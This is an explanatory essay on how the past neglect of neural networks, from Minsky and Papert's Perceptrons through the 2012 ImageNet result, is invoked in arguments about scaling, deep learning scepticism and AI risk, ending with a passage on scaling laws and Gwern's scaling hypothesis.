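# The Neglect of Neural Networks as an Argument in AI Debates

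## What happened to neural networks, and the argument drawn from it

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of the connections from data. Researchers have experimented with such programs since the late 1950s, and modern AI, including chatbots, is built on them. They fell out of favour twice. In the 1970s most AI researchers preferred symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them with explicit rules. Neural networks recovered in the 1980s, but from the mid-1990s until about 2012 most researchers in machine learning (the part of AI in which programs learn from examples) dropped them again for other methods. People with unpopular views about AI now cite this second period of neglect, and how it ended, to argue that the experts were wrong then and may be wrong again.

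### How neural networks lost the field and won it back

The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains how a network learns in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, using the standard example of reading handwritten digits. The network takes the brightness of each pixel as input and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. Each unit in between computes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a number that depends on that average. The weights start out random. For a picture of a 2, the training procedure strengthens the connections that raise the probability of "2" and weakens those that raise the probabilities of other digits. After training on enough pictures, the network usually identifies new ones correctly.

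Networks with several layers of units can represent more than networks with one, but for decades nobody knew an efficient way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method called backpropagation. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards a layer at a time, using the chain rule from calculus to find which way each connection should change. Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, used it to build networks that read bank cheques. According to one account that Lee quotes, these networks at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States.

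These networks failed on larger and more complicated images, and by then researchers had alternatives. The most popular was the support vector machine, which sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It belongs to a family called kernel methods, which compare examples using a similarity function (the kernel), so a simple procedure can draw complicated boundaries. Other researchers used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one thing depends on another. In a podcast conversation quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Hinton said that in the 1990s these alternatives were easier for a novice to apply and did as well as neural networks, or better, on many problems.

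In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, LeCun dated the abandonment of neural networks to the years between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Those years were unpleasant for researchers who stayed in the field. According to KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks. The students feared that reviewers would reject their papers, which happened "quite a bit". In Deep Dojo's version of the conversation, Bengio remembered the reason given as "We don't do neural nets anymore."

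LeCun's recollections are harsher. In March 2026 he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on *Machine Learning*, a podcast series about the field's history, that neural networks had become a topic of mockery and that conferences mostly rejected papers on them until about 2007 or 2008. He had stopped working on them himself around 1996, when his employer broke up and the cheque-reading project dissolved, and spent about five years on image compression before returning. In 2007 he and his allies proposed a workshop to NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the two leading machine learning conferences, whose name has always included the word "neural". The organisers refused, so the group held a "pirate" workshop with money from a Canadian research institute, and hundreds of people came. By then they were calling their subject, the training of neural networks with many layers, "deep learning", a new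 name that LeCun says they chose because people laughed at the old one.

A contest in recognising photographs changed most minds about neural networks. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, had led the building of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. From 2010 she ran a yearly competition on a smaller version with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Programs were usually scored by their top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of their five guesses was right. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the second winner barely improved on the first, and Li began to wonder if the whole project had been a mistake.

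In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network now called AlexNet. Hinton said in a February 2026 *Machine Learning* interview with Mitchell that AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15 or 16 per cent, depending on how one counts, while the best rival systems had levelled off at about 25 per cent. Understanding AI also reports a gap of ten percentage points between AlexNet and the 2011 winner.

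Lee notes that AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. The students could train a network a thousand times larger because they had ImageNet's pictures and ran the training on two graphics chips of the kind sold to video gamers. Hinton's team added some useful tricks, but the idea that won in 2012 was mostly the one the field had put aside.

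Speech recognition had moved to neural networks first. In 2009 two other students of Hinton's showed that a neural network did slightly better than the best existing technology at one part of the task, and the large industrial speech groups soon switched. But ImageNet was the result everybody noticed. Hinton recalls that his most vigorous opponents in computer vision, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, saw the numbers and said he had been right, and that within about a year Zisserman's group was building better networks than his own. Google paid $44 million for the tiny company Hinton had formed with his two ImageNet students. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science.

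### Disfavoured, not banned

This history has given rise to what can be called the exclusion story, which says that experts wrongly shut neural networks out of the leading conferences and that later events proved those experts wrong. The second claim is fairly safe, but the first is overstated. Most of the witnesses were on the winning side and spoke years afterwards, so it is worth checking their accounts against documents from the time.

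Hinton's publication list is a decent check. According to ML Anthology's *Hinton, Geoffrey E*, he had at least one paper at NIPS every year from 1997 to 2010, including five in 2008 and three in 2009. At ICML, the other leading machine learning conference, he had two papers in 2007, none in 2008 and two in 2009. Not all of these concern neural networks, but many do. Several are about restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks with two layers of units, or deep belief nets, which stack such layers. In 2009, two years after NIPS rejected the deep learning workshop, ICML held a workshop on "learning feature hierarchies", and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were among those who wrote its published summary.

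None of Hinton's paper titles from 1999 to 2010 contains the words "neural network". They mention Boltzmann machines, belief nets, products of experts and graphical models, much of which would have sounded to a reviewer like the respectable probabilistic work of the day. This probably helped the papers get accepted, though the titles alone can't prove it.

The list also leaves out rejected papers, and Hinton was already famous. A student of Bengio's with the same idea may well have had much more trouble getting published. So the list doesn't refute Bengio, who claimed only that rejections happened quite a bit and for bad reasons, but it does count against stronger claims. LeCun likes to joke that in 2012 nobody could get a paper into CVPR, the main computer vision conference, if it used neural networks, and that by 2014 nobody could get one in without them. He has a real grievance, because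 CVPR's three reviewers had harshly criticized a paper of his that matched or beat the best methods at labelling every pixel of an image and ran fifty times faster than the nearest competitor. One reviewer, as he remembers it, asked why anyone would learn features that could be built in by hand. But Hinton had two papers at CVPR in 2010, two in 2011 and one in 2012, and at least three of the five have Boltzmann machines or deep models in their titles. LeCun's rejected paper was published at ICML the same year it was rejected.

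By the summer of 2012, some months before the ImageNet result, ICML's reviewers were accepting papers on neural networks and deep learning at a higher rate than average. "Excluded" must therefore mean disfavoured. Researchers who worked on neural networks found it harder to publish and recruit students, and they faced ridicule, but no conference had refused to consider papers on the subject.

### The argument

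Whether the neglect was a reasonable judgement at the time is a separate matter. The argument that people draw from it needs only the bare outline:

1. Most experts dismissed an idea, X.
2. X turned out to be right.
3. Most experts now dismiss another idea, Y.
4. So something follows about Y.

X is neural networks, and Y depends on the speaker. For some people, Y is the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent once they have enough data and computing power. They direct the argument at deep learning sceptics, who doubt that deep learning, or more of it, is enough for human-level AI. For AI risk advocates, Y is their own warning that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, and that this deserves priority. Critics of large language models (neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next)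 have used the same history against supporters of scaling. LeCun, one of these critics, told Mitchell that the lesson of those years was how hard it is to snap people out of a way of thinking, and that one can see the same thing today with language models, which are "sucking the air out of the room".

The second premise is less definite than it looks. AlexNet established that a large neural network could beat the alternatives at recognising photographs, but the people best placed to know disagreed about how much more had turned out to be right. When Communications of the ACM interviewed the three Turing Award winners together, Hinton stressed that neural networks improve automatically with more data and a faster computer. LeCun replied that it frustrated him when people asked whether machines could become more intelligent just by scaling up current methods. He thought the field needed new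 paradigms.

The fourth line is vague because the people who use the argument are often vague there. At least four different conclusions are in circulation.

1. *The dismissal of Y is only weak evidence against Y.* Lee ends his history of AlexNet in Understanding AI this way. The leading AI companies now treat training ever larger models on ever more data as the road to progress, and he observes that this has become a conventional wisdom of its own. He does not predict that scaling will stop working. He thinks there is at least a chance of it within a few years, and that the companies' confidence shouldn't close the question.

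2. *Y is probably true.* Hinton told Mitchell that vision researchers used to say neural networks would never cope with real, high-resolution images, and in 2012 had to eat their words. Then, around 2015, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote (by Hinton's account) that networks might manage to recognise objects but would never handle language, at a time when they were already translating it. A listener who hears this and concludes that neural networks will probably get past the next supposed limit as well has drawn the second conclusion.

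3. *People who were right about X should be believed about Y.* Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and, as he told Galanos (2024) in an oral history interview, used the occasion to warn that AI could threaten humanity's existence, a danger that many people were calling science fiction. Someone who takes the warning seriously because Hinton was right about neural networks when hardly anyone else was is reasoning in this way. The thought behind it is that being right against the odds is a sign of good judgement. Hinton has said something close to that himself, in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, where his advice to young researchers was that people with good intuitions should follow them, whatever others say.

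4. *Y deserves work and money.* This is a conclusion about pursuit, which means working on an idea or funding it in order to find out whether it is right, and one can accept it without believing the idea at all. The plainest example comes from the 1980s, when neural networks were themselves still the Y. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, was at Carnegie Mellon University when Hinton taught there. Newell thought neural networks were nonsense, Hinton told Galanos, but he wasn't certain of it, and he thought a big AI department ought to have one person working on them in case they eventually came to something.

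## 1969–2012: how the neglect was explained, and whether it was reasonable

People were drawing lessons from the neglect of neural networks long before anyone complained about conferences. The earlier version of the story concerns *Perceptrons*, a book that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1969. In the usual telling, they proved that neural networks could not do some very simple things, the field believed them, and research stopped until backpropagation proved them wrong in the 1980s. The proofs were real, but they covered less than the story suggests, and much of the research had stopped before the book came out.

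### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron was a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced in the late 1950s. His Mark 1 machine had 400 inputs in a square grid, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Each intermediate unit received signals from at most 40 inputs through fixed connections. Training changed only the connections from the intermediate units to the outputs.

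The simplest example of the problem is a function called exclusive-or, or XOR. It takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should give 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single output unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and fires if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Such a unit can easily compute "and", which should give 1 only when both inputs are 1: set both weights to 1 and the threshold to 1.5. For XOR it would have to meet four conditions:

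- With both inputs off it must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input on it must fire, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second on it must fire, so *b* > *t*.
- With both on it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work.

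One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. With input weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a single active input gives a total of 1, so the output fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output does not fire. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) documents that researchers knew by the early 1960s that extra layers could solve such problems. But they lacked a good procedure for learning the extra units' weights from examples.

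Minsky and Papert's theorems were about larger versions of the same difficulty. One concerned parity, which is XOR for many inputs: whether the number of active points in a picture is odd or even. Rosenblatt's kind of perceptron, with its intermediate units, can compute parity only if at least one of those units is connected to every point in the picture. Another theorem concerned connectedness, or whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. To compute this, at least one unit must be connected to more and more points as the picture grows, reaching many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100. Minsky and Papert thought the perceptron was appealing because each unit did a small local job and the machine combined the results, so it loses that appeal if a unit must be connected to most of the picture.

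For units that see only a small patch, their proof about connectedness has the same structure as XOR. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves it in two pieces. No unit sees both ends, so the amount each change adds to the machine's total doesn't depend on the other change. To give the right answer for one change, the machine needs that change to raise the total above the threshold. Both changes together then raise it further, and the machine wrongly answers "connected".

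The book proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable connections, the kind that matter today. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to these networks. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Many readers took the theorems and the hunch together as a verdict on the whole approach.

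Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers regarded the simple machine as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished structure. He also pointed out that people are no good at parity either, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots. That was a decent reply for someone trying to model human perception, but it didn't show how to train a larger network.

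### Who needed the story

Olazaran, a sociologist, interviewed 42 people for his study, most of them in late 1989. They included Minsky, Papert, Rumelhart and two officials from the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's work. His chronology greatly weakens the idea that the book killed the field. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks in 1966, when its money ran out, and moved to robotics with symbolic methods. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had turned to antennas and telephone systems. Only Rosenblatt's group was still working seriously on perceptrons in 1969, and it was short of money. Marvin Denicoff, one of the navy officials, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

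The book still mattered, because its main arguments were in circulation by the mid-1960s and Olazaran counts them among the causes of the crisis. But researchers had also failed to solve the training problem, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the only American funder with millions to spend on AI, had chosen the symbolic approach.

Symbolic researchers were the first to benefit from a simpler story. In 1976 Newell and Herbert Simon, his fellow founder of symbolic AI, listed among the evidence for their approach "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how a mind or machine could act intelligently. That argument is much stronger if neural networks had been refuted than if research on them had merely run out of money. In his later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran calls the belief that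 neural networks had to be abandoned the "official" interpretation of the debate, and traces it to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. Minsky did nothing to discourage this belief at the time. He told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those."

In 1986 neural network researchers began telling the story themselves and drew the opposite lesson from it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented backpropagation as the answer to Minsky and Papert's challenge and called the pair's pessimism about multilayer machines "misplaced". A study that DARPA commissioned in 1987 and published in 1988 gave a short version of the history, in which Minsky and Papert pointed out that the perceptron could not solve XOR problems and the agency then largely abandoned neural networks for symbolic methods. The study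 led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, of which DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. By 1988, people were seeking funding with the earlier dismissal in mind, and the exclusion story had most of its present form.

It suited both camps to treat the book as decisive, because the symbolic camp could say it had settled the question and the neural network camp could present it as the famous obstacle they had overcome. This probably helps explain why the simple version lasted. It has since become more exaggerated. Triple Ampersand (2020), in an essay that draws on Olazaran, describes a common belief that the book led to fifteen years without AI research. In fact, symbolic AI, Minsky's own field, was active for most of that time.

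Olazaran's study also calls for some caution. He starts from the view, common among sociologists of science of his generation, that technical superiority never explains why one side wins a dispute, because people decide which side is superior by settling the dispute. He concludes that nothing in Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically compelling, but his method would have led him to say the same about any controversy. The dates and the funders' testimony don't depend on that method, and they are the best part of the study. One funder's testimony even counts against his conclusion. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's navy money, thought a larger machine would have been pointless in the 1960s because "the means of implementation were not there".

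### The reply of 1988

Minsky and Papert answered their critics in an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*. They wrote that backpropagation was only a particular way of computing a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the error fastest. Repeatedly stepping in that direction is a form of hill-climbing. They said everyone in the early years had known that hill-climbing worked on easy problems and almost always became impractical on bigger ones.

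Minsky and Papert singled out one of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's own examples, a network that learned parity for four inputs. There are only 16 possible input patterns, but training took 2,825 presentations of each, or 45,200 trials in total. Minsky and Papert said that nobody could tell whether that was good or bad without knowing why it took so many trials.

Rumelhart and his colleagues had already conceded that their method was not guaranteed to find the lowest error. In a network with one layer of adjustable connections, the error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and training will find it. Extra layers can create other hollows, called local minima, in which training may get stuck. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this hardly ever mattered in their simulations. Minsky and Papert replied that small simulations were no guide to large problems.

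This was wrong as a forecast, since the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had learned by the same kind of hill-climbing, but it was a fair criticism in 1988. Nobody then had a theory of which problems the method could solve, or had demonstrated it on anything very large. Minsky also told Olazaran that "efficient" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, but that by 1989 a million was "not so bad".

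The two also disputed their role in the story. Papert complained in *One AI or Many?*, an essay from the same period published on The Daily Papert, that the standard history of neural networks cast him in "a romantic story" with fairy-tale overtones. He said that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of it reported surprising things that perceptrons *could* do. He had a point about the theorems. But he and Minsky had also said that they wrote the book partly because money and effort were going into "misleading attempts" to apply such networks, so they had reason to expect that people would read it as a case against them.

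### The reasons experts had the second time

When Olazaran finished his thesis in 1991, neural networks were booming, and he was confident that this time neither side would be rejected. Within a few years machine learning researchers were dropping neural networks again, and there was no famous book to blame. In *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Liu (2024) remarks that this second decline came with no controversy or mythology, and sets out to collect recollections that might explain it.

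The rival methods had real advantages. Training a support vector machine can't get stuck at an inferior solution, so a standard procedure finds the best answer for the data and settings it has. Training a neural network starts from random weights and can produce a different result each time. Researchers might have accepted this if neural networks had done much better on the usual tests, but by Hinton's own account they often didn't. A young researcher in 1998 could have chosen a support vector machine without being prejudiced against neural networks, because it was easier to use and came with a theory.

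The tests in use also had few examples for large networks to learn from. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, recalled in a 2021 interview that the best-known collection of handwritten digits had somewhere between a few thousand and a hundred thousand examples, though he wasn't sure of the number. A network with many adjustable weights can fit a small collection closely without learning anything that holds for new cases. The ImageNet competition, which used a far larger collection, began only in 2010.

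Another explanation was that computers were too slow. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1980s, Norvig heard Hinton speak about neural networks and went back to the laboratory to build one with his friends, writing everything themselves. The network learned XOR and then something slightly harder. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and then for another day without settling on an answer, so they gave up and went back to symbolic methods. Norvig thinks a modern computer might have finished it in five seconds. This happened before the second period of neglect, but it shows how little an open-minded person could learn from an honest attempt on a slow machine.

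Neural networks were also hard to debug, which made other people's results hard to reproduce. Liu quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who warned in 2019 that a network with a mistake in its program will usually train anyway and just "silently work a bit worse". Widrow had a similar experience with hardware around 1962, when his group rushed to finish a machine for a meeting, demonstrated it successfully, and later found that about a quarter of its circuits were defective. Because networks tolerate such faults, an outsider can't tell from a poor result whether the idea is bad or the program has a bug. Hinton's and LeCun's groups knew the tricks for getting networks to work, but someone who tried one for a month and got mediocre results had reason to move on, so the low opinion of networks could spread without anyone being dishonest or stupid.

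### The evidence they discounted

Some neural networks did work, however. LeCun's cheque readers succeeded in banks, which was a harder test than most published benchmarks. Experts knew that neural networks were good at reading handwriting. Norvig's interviewer remembered the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller telling him, in about 2003, that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were so ad hoc that people shouldn't focus on them.

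This is one man's memory of a conversation nearly twenty years earlier, but if it's right, the complaint had some substance. Norvig recalled researchers discussing what change to make for digit number 347, which suggests that they were fitting the system to individual examples. Good results from a system adjusted that closely to one task might be little evidence that the approach would work on others. Still, banks were using the networks to read cheques they hadn't been tuned on. In hindsight, Norvig thought the digit results should have been taken as a sign of a good approach, since they were better than anything else at the time.

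In 2012 LeCun complained to the chair of CVPR about the reviews of his image-labelling paper. Those reviews are harder to defend. LeCun was an interested party, and one set of bad reviews proves little about a whole field. But if he remembers the reviews correctly, the reviewer who objected to learned features had none of the excuses available in 1998. There was enough data, the machine was fast enough, and the reviewers had the results in front of them.

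### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the best-known attempt to explain the neglect without blaming anyone's judgement. Sara Hooker, then at Google, uses the phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost this lottery for decades. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation and the layered design LeCun used for images.

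Hooker's explanation is based on how computers do arithmetic. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which involves a huge number of simple operations that could all happen at once. An ordinary processor works through instructions one after another and has to move data to and from memory over a narrow channel. A graphics chip does many simple operations in parallel, because drawing a video game requires it. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to pick out cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

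Software also contributed to the neglect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logic and symbolic rules but were awkward for writing neural networks.

Older testimony supports the same view, including Yovits's remark about the 1960s and an admission by Minsky, who had built a small neural network machine in 1951. Minsky told his 1981 interviewer that he gave up on the idea after deciding it was either a bad one or would need thousands or millions of neurons, and he "couldn't afford to try to build a machine like that".

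The hardware lottery convincingly explains why neural networks didn't win sooner, but it explains less well why people scorned them. Slow machines could justify waiting, but Bengio remembered people rejecting neural networks outright. The hardware wasn't entirely a matter of luck either, because expert opinion had helped decide what it was good at. Several of the special-purpose AI computers of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, were designed for logic programming. Hooker also cites researchers who ran neural networks on graphics chips as early as 2004, eight years before the ImageNet result. She concedes that it is hard to know how any idea would have done on different machines.

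### Bad judgement or changed conditions?

The case for bad judgement rests mostly on the last few years before 2012, when graphics chips were already cheap, neural networks had done well in speech recognition, and LeCun had competitive results in vision. The case for changed conditions is stronger for the decade before that. It is also supported by how quickly a neural network won the ImageNet competition, which was then only in its third year. Once a large enough test existed, the experts' mistake about image recognition lasted about two years, and the leading opponents conceded as soon as they saw the results. However, someone might have built such a test sooner if more people had believed that large networks would benefit from it, though this can't be tested.

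Until some time in the mid-2000s, most experts seem to have been right that other methods were the better choice for most problems. Their mistake was to treat this as a permanent fact about neural networks, when it depended on the computers and data of the time. Readers made the same mistake in 1969, when they applied theorems about one kind of network to all of them.

Anyone who cites the case today needs different evidence depending on which explanation they accept. If the experts judged badly, today's experts may be judging badly too. But the person citing the case should be able to point to something like LeCun's paper, a result that beats existing methods on the field's own tests and that reviewers reject because of the kind of method it uses. It isn't enough that most experts are unconvinced, because they are also unconvinced by ideas that are wrong.

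If conditions changed, the case gives little reason to distrust how experts read the evidence they have, but it does give a reason to ask whether their verdict is out of date. Someone who cites the case in defense of another idea then has to name the condition that is missing and explain why it will soon be met. Supporters of neural networks could name the missing condition. Hooker notes that a collection of essays Hinton co-edited in the 1980s already argued that such networks needed massively parallel hardware. The same defense isn't available for an idea that still fails with all the data and computing power its supporters said it needed.

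## 2012–2021: supporters of scaling turn the story against sceptics

AlexNet's victory showed that one large network could win one contest. Over the next few years, some researchers drew from it the much bolder conclusion that networks would keep improving as they grew, perhaps all the way to general intelligence. By 2020 they were defending that conclusion with measurements and with the story of how experts had once been wrong about neural networks.

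The idea that size might be enough was not new. In a recollection that Liu reprints, Minsky said that early in his career he had "the naive idea" that a big enough network "might get lucky and acquire the ability to envision things in its head". By 2010 or 2011 Sutskever, one of the two students behind AlexNet and later a founder of OpenAI, had more specific reasons to believe it. He explained them in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from shortly before the pandemic. In 2010 the researcher James Martens had trained a ten-layer network from scratch. Sutskever reasoned that a person can recognise an object in a tenth of a second, when neurons in the brain have time to fire only about ten times. Ten layers should therefore be enough for a machine to do the same, if someone trained a large enough network on enough labelled pictures. His main doubt was whether there was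 enough computing power, and Krizhevsky resolved it by writing very fast code for graphics chips.

This was a good argument and led to a correct prediction, but it covered only what people can do in a tenth of a second. It gave no reason to think larger networks could follow a long argument or plan a journey, and by 2018 critics were saying that larger networks couldn't.

### The sceptics' case in 2018

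Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, was the best-known critic. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He argued for keeping it as one tool among many and recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation.

Marcus listed ten problems and traced many of them to a weakness he had found in a 1997 experiment. He had trained small networks to return whatever binary number he put in, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks reproduced some even numbers that weren't in the training set, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so during training the output unit for the last digit had never needed to switch on. Marcus tried adding more units and more layers,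 but neither helped.

He thought the much larger networks of 2018 had the same trouble. They did well on cases between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them. One of his examples came from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who had cut the average accuracy of sixteen models on a reading test from 75 to 36 per cent by adding distracting sentences to the passages.

The history of neural networks doesn't answer this objection, because Marcus was arguing that one kind of failure persists as networks get bigger, not that networks were unfashionable or too small. A supporter of scaling could reply by showing that larger networks do generalise beyond their training examples, or by collecting so much data that few questions fall outside it. Marcus partly conceded the second reply, writing that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be "little need for any other technique",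 but his point was that nobody has infinite data.

His claims about particular tasks have held up less well. He thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son. Language models now answer such questions routinely.

Some of the replies did not engage with the experiment. Synced's *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that one respondent counted "exactly zero" valuable recommendations from Marcus. A Reddit user came away more convinced that deep learning was the future, "if that is the best the critics can do". That is a poor inference, since an idea can be false even when its critics argue badly.

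### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), gave supporters of scaling a much better historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from four main cases that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

In 1997 a machine that searched through enormous numbers of chess moves beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers who had tried to write human understanding of chess into their programs were "not good losers", according to Sutton. They complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition held by DARPA in the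 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once programmed machines to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks later replaced those methods.

Sutton saw the same four steps each time:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
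3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computing power into search and learning.

Sutton's argument is stronger than the exclusion story because it draws on several fields, and neural networks weren't the most successful method in all of them. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess machine. In speech recognition, the statistical methods that succeeded were hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states with probabilities attached. Neural networks later displaced these too. Sutton also identifies computing power as the missing condition each time. He argues that its cost falls exponentially, while most researchers choose their methods as if the supply were fixed.

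Still, Sutton picked the cases himself and left out projects that failed despite having plenty of computing power. All four cases are games or perception tasks, where it is fairly easy to tell right answers from wrong ones. He also draws too sharp a line between general methods and human knowledge. He acknowledges that modern vision networks keep "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution, the layered design LeCun used, applies the same small detector to every part of a picture. This builds in the human knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton could fairly answer that this is very little knowledge compared with what the older systems contained.

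The bigger gap in his lesson is that he recommends a broad kind of method without indicating how much computing power any particular goal needs, or whether the networks of 2019 were the right use of that power.

### A trend that could be measured

Researchers had been collecting such quantities for about ten years. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford ran small experiments on network size in the late 2000s. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter to readers from the end of 2024, Ng singles out a diagram by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee showing that larger versions did better across a range of models. He calls it the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, with scaling up as its first goal.

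Ng later worked at the Chinese company Baidu, where his team looked for a precise rule relating error to the amount of training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Ardalani and colleagues found that error in vision, language and speech tasks fell as a power of the amount of data. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted error from the size of both the data and the model.

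The version that became famous came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). They measured each model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. In words, their law is that multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage, as long as data and computing power don't run short. As a formula, with *L* for the loss and *N* for the number of parameters:

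$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here *N*c is a constant, about 88 trillion, whose value depends on how the researchers divide text into units and has no deeper meaning. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or about 0.95, so the loss falls by 5 per cent. This holds whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The loss falls steadily, but halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

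The arrangement of the network hardly affected its performance. A wide network with six layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This fitted Sutton's lesson well, because increasing a network's size improved performance much more than clever design did.

Kaplan and colleagues also had some evidence on Marcus's worry. They trained their models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The loss on these other texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell along with the loss on web pages as the models grew. So larger models were also getting better at kinds of text they hadn't trained on. But books and Wikipedia are still ordinary English, and generalizing to them is much easier than generalizing from even numbers to odd.

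The paper acknowledged that there was no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to say when to trust them. The trends had to level off eventually, because nobody can predict language perfectly. Two of the paper's formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by then. The paper also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at tasks people care about.

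In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in Kaplan's study. Brown and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the loss stayed close to the predicted curve as computing power grew by another two orders of magnitude. This tested the prediction, because the loss could have departed from the curve at that scale. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, with no further training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about the model, quotes one participant as saying that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

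### Gwern's essay

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made the fullest case for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. His strong form of the hypothesis holds that once a network design scales, making it larger should be enough to produce more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way for a network to do well on ever more varied data.

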